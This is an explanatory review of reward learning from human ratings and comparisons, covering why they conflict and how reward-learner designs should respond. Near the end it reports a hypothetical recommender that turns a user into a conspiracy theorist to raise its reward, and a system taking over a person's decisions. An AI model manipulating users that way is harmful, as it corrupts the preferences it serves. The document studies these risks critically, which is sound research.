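Mixing ratings and comparisons did better when a few items had extreme scores, errors about the best items counted most, and the learner used early ratings to decide which items to compare. The ratings roughly identify the good items, and the comparisons then separate the best from the very good. In these tests, a comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. In the most favourable case, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with one kind of answer to over 0.9 with a mixture. Using anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well.

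Fageot and colleagues generated choices and ratings from the same scores, so their results show that mixing the two can help when people's choices and ratings also come from the same scores. It made little difference if the model assumed the wrong distribution for the answers. They did not generate choices from one set of scores and ratings from another, which is what the constructed-preference view would require.

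Some researchers train reward learners on ratings alone. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use people's ratings of recorded robot behaviour, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". An earlier method by White and colleagues assigned each rating a fixed band of rewards and pushed the predicted reward of every performance with that rating toward the middle of the band. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can rule out the person's actual reward, since two performances can both be good without being equally good. Their method takes one performance with each rating and requires only that the predicted rewards put them in the right order.

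The designer then doesn't have to convert ratings into exact amounts of reward. In simulated robot tasks, the new method did as well as or better than existing methods based on ratings or preferences. It also beat the earlier rating method on two robot tasks using ratings from people. But the proof assumes that each person has one fixed reward and sorts performances into classes without error. If that were true, every choice that contradicted the ratings would be a mistake in choosing.

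The method also lets raters add or merge classes during training, because people's standards shift as they see better performances. A "good" rating early in training may mean something different from one at the end, even if the reward has stayed the same.

### When no reward fits the choices

Choices can conflict with one another even without ratings. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley–Terry model learns in that case. The model can fit a set of choices exactly only if the odds multiply across pairs. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in each pair, so the odds of choosing A over C must be 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

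When the odds don't multiply, the standard fitting procedure finds the rewards whose predicted choice probabilities are closest, on average, to the real ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Pairs that appear more often in the data count more in the average.

This weighting can matter a lot when choices form a cycle. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the model gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts that each option will be chosen 50% of the time in every pair. If the first two pairs appear ten times as often as the third, the model ranks A first and C last, and predicts that people will choose A over C about 81% of the time, although they choose C 73% of the time.

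Pukdee and colleagues analyse only comparisons, but the learner in the earlier example compromises between choices and ratings for the same reason. In both cases, no single reward fits all the answers, so the learned reward depends on the mix of questions.

Their results also show that a good fit is weak evidence that people have a latent utility. Suppose an engineer builds comparisons without asking anyone, drawing each "preferred" answer from a good language model and each "rejected" answer, independently, from a bad one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these data exactly. The reward it recovers for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the good model to its probability under the bad one, which need not match the value any person places on the answer.

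### How often people's ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often ratings and choices conflict. They used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Of 26 online workers, 13 rated single answers from 1 to 7 and 13 compared the pairs, with the option of calling two answers equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgements of three. They then checked whether the ratings put each pair in the same order as the comparisons. They repeated the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, as the judge of about 42,000 pairs.

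In the reported results, choices and ratings disagreed in roughly 60% of cases, both for people and for the language model. Regrouping the figures shows that most of these disagreements involve a tie.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result both ways | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one response mode only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite orders | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite orders, as a share of pairs without ties | 34% | 38% |

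Only the last two rows correspond to preference reversals. Someone who rates two answers 5 and then slightly prefers one of them hasn't contradicted herself, because a seven-point scale is too coarse to record a slight preference. But when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing.

Noise could account for much of this disagreement. If each method picked the worse answer 22% of the time, with independent errors, the two methods would disagree on 34% of the pairs without ties, and two rounds of the same method would disagree just as often. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the workers contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice. The nearest substitute is the agreement between different people, which Bansal and colleagues report.

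One worker's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a pair equal. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agreed 63.1% of the time. Changing the response mode therefore seems to have produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. Random answers with the same frequencies would score about 56%, so both figures are only a little above chance. They aren't fully comparable, because combining three people's answers removes some noise, which should have raised the agreement between ratings and comparisons. The response mode may have a real effect, but the data can't separate it from noise or from differences between the two groups of workers.

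Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown together. These ratings ordered the answers differently from ratings of the same answers shown separately 58% of the time, which is about as often as ratings disagreed with comparisons. This suggests that the disagreement is not mainly caused by asking for a number instead of a choice. Either the ratings were very noisy, or seeing both answers at once changes how people judge them. Choosing and pricing bets differ in the same way, because people see both bets when they choose but price each one separately.

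Bansal and colleagues' explanation is that people attend to different qualities in the two tasks. They write in their abstract that people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, the workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while the workers who rated them marked it down for being dense. These examples don't establish a consistent direction of bias.

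The response mode also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate above that of randomly picked answers.

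| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compare answers | Gain when people rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training a reward model on comparisons looks twice as good as training it on ratings when people compare the results, but no better when they rate them. The experiment used 553 instructions, so differences of a few points could be chance. But it shows why developers shouldn't evaluate a reward model using only the response mode it was trained on.

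### When language models are the judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, which they can ask the same question repeatedly. Repeated answers should make it easier to separate noise from the effect of the response mode, and they also show how noisy some of these models are as judges.

Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Their instructions allowed only two responses, so the 47% of pairs recorded as ties are apparently pairs on which the model contradicted itself. Choosing at random would produce ties half the time. When choices are this inconsistent within one response mode, a conflict between modes is weak evidence about whether the model has a stable ranking. GPT-4, a stronger model, still gave conflicting ratings and comparisons in 50% of cases, again counting ties.

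In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied whether irrelevant features affect comparisons more than scores. They used four open-weight language models as judges, two each from the Llama and Qwen families. After recording which of two answers a judge preferred, they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately from 1 to 7.

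These percentages measure how often the same response mode gives a different result after a change that shouldn't matter, not how often comparisons and scores disagree. Some close preferences would flip after any rewording, so without a flip rate for repeated judgements or neutral rewordings, we can't tell how much of the 35% comes from style and how much from noise.

A second test is more informative because the correct judgment is known. Tripathi and colleagues asked the judges only whether answers followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, which a computer program can check. When two answers followed the instructions equally well but differed in style, the judges' separate scores were tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When the judges compared the two answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they had that option.

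The judges' inability to tell answers apart doesn't fully explain the tied scores. When one answer broke some of the instructions, scores identified the better answer about equally well whether or not the worse one sounded assertive. Comparisons were much less accurate when the worse answer sounded assertive, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions. Choosing was therefore the distorted response mode here. As with the $2 card, this doesn't show that answers have a true value when there is no standard to check them against.

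Comparisons by language models can also conflict. On a public collection of answers, Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 10.8% of cases with a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a larger one. Replacing one of three answers changed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the layout. Noise could explain some of these results.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports similar trouble in people, based on a human baseline for *Sage*, its test of language-model judges. Even qualified annotators often gave inconsistent or circular preferences among complex, high-quality answers. The researchers never showed them two pairs from the same question in a row, to make it harder for them to copy their earlier answers. The paper concludes that treating human judgements as an absolute gold standard is precarious.

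*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) sets out three measurements that could separate noise from mode effects: how consistently a judge repeats its own choices, how consistently it repeats its own scores, and whether its choices look decisive when its average scores are nearly equal. One of its hypotheses is that choices will often flip between repetitions when average scores are close. Such flips would be consistent with a single reward, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts choice probabilities near 50% when two rewards are close. A judge that almost always chose A, but whose scores reliably averaged higher for B, would be much harder to explain with a single reward.

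Disagreement rates also depend heavily on which pairs researchers select. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons conflicted more often when the ratings were close together. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs explain why language-model judges contradict themselves and disagree with people. It adds that the pairs responsible for most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. A developer could therefore see choices and ratings conflict on many close pairs and still learn a useful reward. Conflicts where each response mode clearly and repeatedly favours a different answer would be rarer but would harm the learned reward more.

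## What each view implies for the design of a reward learner

A reward learner design that works well when comparisons and ratings conflict because of noise can do harm when they conflict because people construct their preferences as they answer.

Suppose annotators compare two chatbot answers, A and B, and choose A 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this puts A's reward 0.85 above B's. Annotators also rate both answers, and B scores 0.5 higher on average. For simplicity, assume that ratings and rewards use the same scale, that annotators are all alike, and that the difference between one person's two ratings has a variance of 1. If a learner pools n_c comparisons and n_r pairs of ratings by multiplying their likelihoods, as in the previous section, its estimate of d = r(A) − r(B) solves

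n_c(0.7 − σ(d)) = n_r(d + 0.5).

| Comparisons | Pairs of ratings | Estimate of d | Standard error | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −0.24 | 0.09 | B |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.24 | 0.03 | B |
| 250 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.08 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 100 | +0.43 | 0.05 | A |

The learner ranks A first whenever there are more than 2.5 comparisons for each pair of ratings. More data in the same proportions makes the learner more confident but doesn't change the ranking. If the designer chose the proportions because ratings were cheap, the answer the chatbot learns to give depends on the price of annotation.

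### If the gap is noise

Pooling is the right method if one latent utility governs both comparisons and ratings and the errors are random. The separate estimates should then converge as data accumulate, so the designer can check whether noise explains the gap between them before pooling. With 10 comparisons and 10 pairs of ratings, the gap between estimates of 0.85 and −0.5 is about 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance. With 100 of each, the same gap is 5.6 standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance.

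The main cost of treating the gap between response modes as noise is paying for more answers. If the gap isn't noise, the extra answers give unwarranted confidence in the learned values. Estimating a separate noise level for each response mode doesn't solve the problem, because it only changes how many comparisons it takes for the learner to rank option A above option B.

### If one response mode is biased

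A designer who suspects a response-mode bias can add an offset for each response mode. The offset has to depend on some feature of the answers, because one that is the same for every answer cancels when we subtract B's rating from A's. The model of Fageot and colleagues includes a constant offset of this kind, a learned threshold that separates good ratings from bad.

Suppose B is longer than A, and the learner estimates, for each response mode, how much extra credit B gets for its length. At least three sets of estimates fit the data perfectly.

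| Assumption | r(A) − r(B) | Extra credit for B when comparing | Extra credit for B when rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons are accurate | 0.85 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Ratings are accurate | −0.50 | −1.35 | 0 |
| Both are equally distorted | 0.175 | −0.675 | 0.675 |

The rows differ on which answer is better, but as with the two bets, more data of the same kind cannot show which row is right. A designer who adds an offset only to the ratings is assuming that the first row is right.

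To find out which response mode is biased, the designer needs items whose value she already knows, like the $2 card used to test selling prices. She could take an answer C and make a padded version D, adding words that contribute nothing until D is longer than C by as much as B is longer than A. If annotators choose C and D equally often but rate D 1.35 higher, the ratings are biased, and correcting them puts A ahead by 0.85. If annotators rate C and D equally but choose C 79% of the time, the comparisons are biased, and correcting them puts B ahead by 0.5.

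Anchors are easiest to find for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as arithmetic or formatting, but developers most need human judgement for tasks a program can't check. A bias measured on padded instructions may not carry over to advice for someone who is grieving. Developers can also build their conclusion into the anchor by treating a preference for longer answers as an error, when some readers may really like them.

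### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias

The three rows illustrate a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, where the planner turns the reward into behaviour:

p(R) = π.

The planner p contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both p and the reward R. But any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward was. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward.

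This makes it risky to act on a guess about the person's reward, because whatever a system does, the person might have a reward under which it does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

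- The person wants nothing, and her behaviour has no purpose.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to do anything else, and always fails.

Given a description of an annotator's behaviour, these explanations take only a few more words to state. A sensible explanation is probably longer because it must also say how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is longer and call this a conjecture. They prove that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, an annotator who usually chooses A could prefer A and usually choose well, or prefer B and usually choose badly.

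They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want or what counts as reasoning well. Observation alone cannot supply them. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they wanted. In one published example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. If we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, we could tell which she wanted, but only if we already knew how to interpret her thoughts. Eye-tracking data on annotators would have the same limitation.

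The theorem allows any planner, however strange, so it doesn't show that modest assumptions will fail.

### Which assumptions help

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested modest assumptions on simulated people moving through small grid mazes with good and bad squares. Some of these demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of them also made random errors. The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations and had to infer which squares were valuable. The table shows the share of the available reward that a perfect planner collected using the inferred values, averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator.

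| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator makes only random errors | 79.7% |
| The demonstrator has the same unknown biases in every maze | 2.6% |
| The same, and plans nearly perfectly | 86.4% |
| The same unknown biases, with known rewards in some mazes | 89.5% |

Assuming only that the biases stay the same barely helped the learner, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Also assuming that people are nearly rational, or giving the learner anchors, helped a great deal.

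These results are less encouraging for anchors than they look. The learner knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes, and no chatbot developer could know that large a proportion. The neural network also imitated the demonstrators' planning imperfectly. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, a learner with an exact model of perfect planning got 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% for the learner with anchors. But the learner with that exact model got only 8.7% when the demonstrator made random errors. An assumption about bias is therefore very valuable if it is correct, but can be worse than having no detailed model if it is wrong.

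Shah and colleagues call constant biases a very strong assumption. It is clearly false for preference reversals, where the bias changes with the response mode, so a designer would need separate anchors for comparing and for rating.

A known bias can help a learner infer rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a learner can't infer anything about the rewards from her path. An optimist mistakenly takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows about her optimism can infer which reward is larger.

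### If preferences are ranges

If annotators have no exact value for each answer, the learner could store a range for d, the difference in value between two answers. In the example, d would run from −0.5 to 0.85. The learner would rank one answer above another only when the whole range lies on one side of zero, so it would leave A and B unranked. If comparisons put another answer 1.5 ahead of its rival and ratings put it 0.4 ahead, the whole range would be above zero, and the learner could safely rank that answer higher.

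Annotators also need a way to decline to choose. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) lets people call two robot behaviours equivalent, and the learner counts that answer as half a vote for each. Half votes pull the two rewards together, which is right for someone who is indifferent but wrong for someone who is unsure. An annotator who is unsure about two written answers, A and B, may stay unsure after someone corrects a typing error in B. Half votes would then train the learner to give A the same reward as both versions of B, although the corrected version is better.

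A threshold handles this better. Suppose people choose only when their impression of the difference is larger than t:

P(chooses A) = σ(d − t), and P(chooses B) = σ(−d − t).

Suppose people judge A against B by the difference in value, d, plus logistic noise. They choose A if the result is above a threshold t, choose B if it is below −t, and otherwise decline to choose. If 40% choose A, 15% choose B and 45% decline, then d is 0.66 and t is 1.07. The learner could leave a pair unranked when d is between −t and t. But t has to be lower for pairs that are easy to compare, such as two versions of B, so the designer needs enough data to estimate how t varies between pairs.

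The chatbot still has to reply when the learner abstains. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied what a system should do when two learned rewards conflict. They point out that multiplying likelihoods works badly if one source rests on a false assumption, because every candidate reward then fits at least one source poorly. They prefer to keep a wide set of possible rewards and have the system do what is useful under many of them.

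In one example, Alice asks for the shortest flight, but she has tended to book cheap ones. The options are a nine-hour flight for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. If the assistant averaged the rewards inferred from her request and her past bookings, it would book the five-hour flight, which neither supports. An assistant that treats every trade-off between the two rewards as possible would ask her what she prefers. In a simulated kitchen, where one reward favoured cake and the other favoured toast, the desired behaviour was to make dough, which both recipes need, and then wait.

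Their method generates behaviour that sometimes follows one reward and sometimes the other, then looks for rewards that would explain the mixture. They prove that acting on any reward found this way is never worse than acting on the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest, and they tested the method only in the kitchen, where it sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough. Caution also doesn't help if both sources share a mistake. For example, if annotators overrate confident answers both when comparing and when rating, the true reward may lie outside the range the two sources cover.

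If asking is impossible, the designer could choose the option with the smaller worst possible loss. Choosing A could lose up to 0.5 and choosing B up to 0.85, so A is safer. This rule depends heavily on converting ratings and comparisons to the same scale correctly.

### If preferences are constructed

If people form one value when comparing and another when rating, the reward becomes r(x, m), which depends on the response mode m as well as the answer x. In the example, A is 0.85 better for someone comparing and 0.5 worse for someone rating, and neither figure is a mistake. An anchor can't resolve the difference because there is no single value to correct toward. The developer still has to train one chatbot and has roughly three options.

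The designer can choose a response mode and defend the choice. Someone who reads one reply at a time is in much the same position as a person rating it, while someone picking between two drafts is comparing. If both situations matter, the designer can give comparisons a weight of w and ratings a weight of 1 − w. A then wins if w is above 0.37. Pooling also weights the two modes, by their shares of the data, so setting w explicitly may be no more arbitrary. But the data can't show that the designer chose well. If comparing leads people to neglect tone, for example, a reward learned only from comparisons will neglect it too.

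She can also keep only the rankings on which both response modes agree, much as Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only when no choice contradicts that ranking. This may discard most of the data, since ratings and comparisons agreed on only about 41% of pairs in Bansal and colleagues' study. Pukdee and colleagues show that a learner needs fewer comparisons when the differences between items are large and the comparisons link the items well. Discarding conflicting pairs should leave pairs with larger differences, but it may remove the links between items. If ratings and comparisons always conflict when one answer is detailed and the other is short, the remaining data won't show how to rank detailed answers against short ones. The reward model will still score both, but its scores will be guesses.

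The last option is to show annotators their conflicting answers and give them time to reconsider. This is slow and expensive, and the revised answers may depend on how the designer presents the conflict. It makes most sense for a small number of important questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone in danger.

A learner can also model how the response mode changes how much people care about each quality. Suppose A is one unit more accurate than B, and B is one unit more detailed. If accuracy has a weight of 1 in both modes, but detail has a weight of 0.15 in comparisons and 1.5 in ratings, we get the observed differences of 0.85 and −0.5. With enough other pairs, a learner could estimate these weights and predict new conflicts. With the weights above, comparisons and ratings would conflict whenever one answer's lead in accuracy is between 0.15 and 1.5 times its deficit in detail.

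Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use a similar structure for robots. A person's concern for safety stays fixed, but keeping away from the stove matters more as it gets hotter. With simulated users, their method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives, and 12 people used it to teach a robot their own preferences. However, a hot stove is a good reason to care more about distance, while being asked for a rating is not obviously a reason to care more about detail. The same mathematics therefore doesn't show that a reward learner should respect both sets of weights.

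### When the learner's questions shape the answers

Some learners select their own questions. In the example, one pair of ratings reduces the uncertainty about d as much as at least four comparisons do. If a pair of ratings takes the same effort as one comparison, a learner that always selects the most informative question will collect only ratings and rank B first, without detecting that ratings and comparisons conflict.

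Questions can also change what people want. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that arbitrary first prices influenced later ones, and Hoeffler and Ariely found that preferences became steadier as people made choices. An annotator may therefore learn what to look for from the early questions, and her later consistency may be partly a result of the questions the designer chose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if people construct preferences by interacting with a deployed AI system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimise.

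*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes deliberately rewording the question so that annotators' answers better fit the learner's assumptions. One version asked people to focus on how much a robot's behaviour improved its expected reward, and the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Another asked them to focus on regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. This helped with larger datasets but not smaller ones. Rewording is a sensible way to reduce bias when the experimenter has an independent standard for the right behaviour. Without one, it may only teach people to give answers that fit the model.

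The danger is greater when a system gains from changing its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He dislikes the first one, so the system receives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one brings a reward of +100. If the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at the time of each interaction, it will convert him whenever it expects more than two interactions.

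Training on Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would train the system to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change and found serious flaws in all of them. Some rewarded undesirable influence, while others were so restrictive that the system could do nothing in many situations.

Modelling people's biases doesn't remove this incentive and may strengthen it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that knows a person is irrational can increase her expected reward by taking over her decisions. Their model has no term for the value of deciding for oneself, so a designer would have to add one.

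### Telling the cases apart

Before looking for a bias, the designer should have the same people both compare and rate the options. The example assumed that annotators were alike, but the same figures could come from a mixed group of people whose choices always match their own ratings. Suppose 70% of them rate A about 0.15 higher and always choose it, while 30% rate B about 2.03 higher and always choose that. A then wins 70% of comparisons, even though B's average rating is 0.5 higher. In that case, the designer has to decide whether a large group's slight preference should outweigh a small group's strong one.

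If individuals do contradict themselves, these tests can help to find out why.

| Test | Result | Likely case | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the questions some days later | Ratings and comparisons each change often, and their averages converge | Noise | Pool and collect more |
| Add items of known value | One response mode errs regularly, and correcting it predicts new answers | Response-mode bias | Correct that response mode |
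| Offer "not sure", then slightly improve one answer | People remain unsure | Ranges | Store intervals and abstain |
| Randomly vary wording, order and early questions | Judgements follow these changes, even after careful thought | Constructed preferences | Justify a response mode or keep agreed rankings |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend several of these checks in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers that people construct on the spot, answers distorted by the measurement process, and answers from people with no opinion. They would exclude or downweight answers of the last kind, since someone who gives very different ratings to a routine greeting is probably not expressing any value. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

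That is a large change, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Removing annotators at random would change some verdicts too, and people who answer consistently can still be biased. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants gave steady prices that bore little relation to their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency while answering a different question from everyone else. Asking annotators what they took the question to mean would catch some of these cases.

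To test whether a system is changing its users' preferences, developers could randomly assign people to a new chatbot or an older one, then ask both groups to compare and rate the same unfamiliar answers. If the groups differ, the new chatbot has changed how people judge answers, and any rise in its ratings may partly reflect that change.
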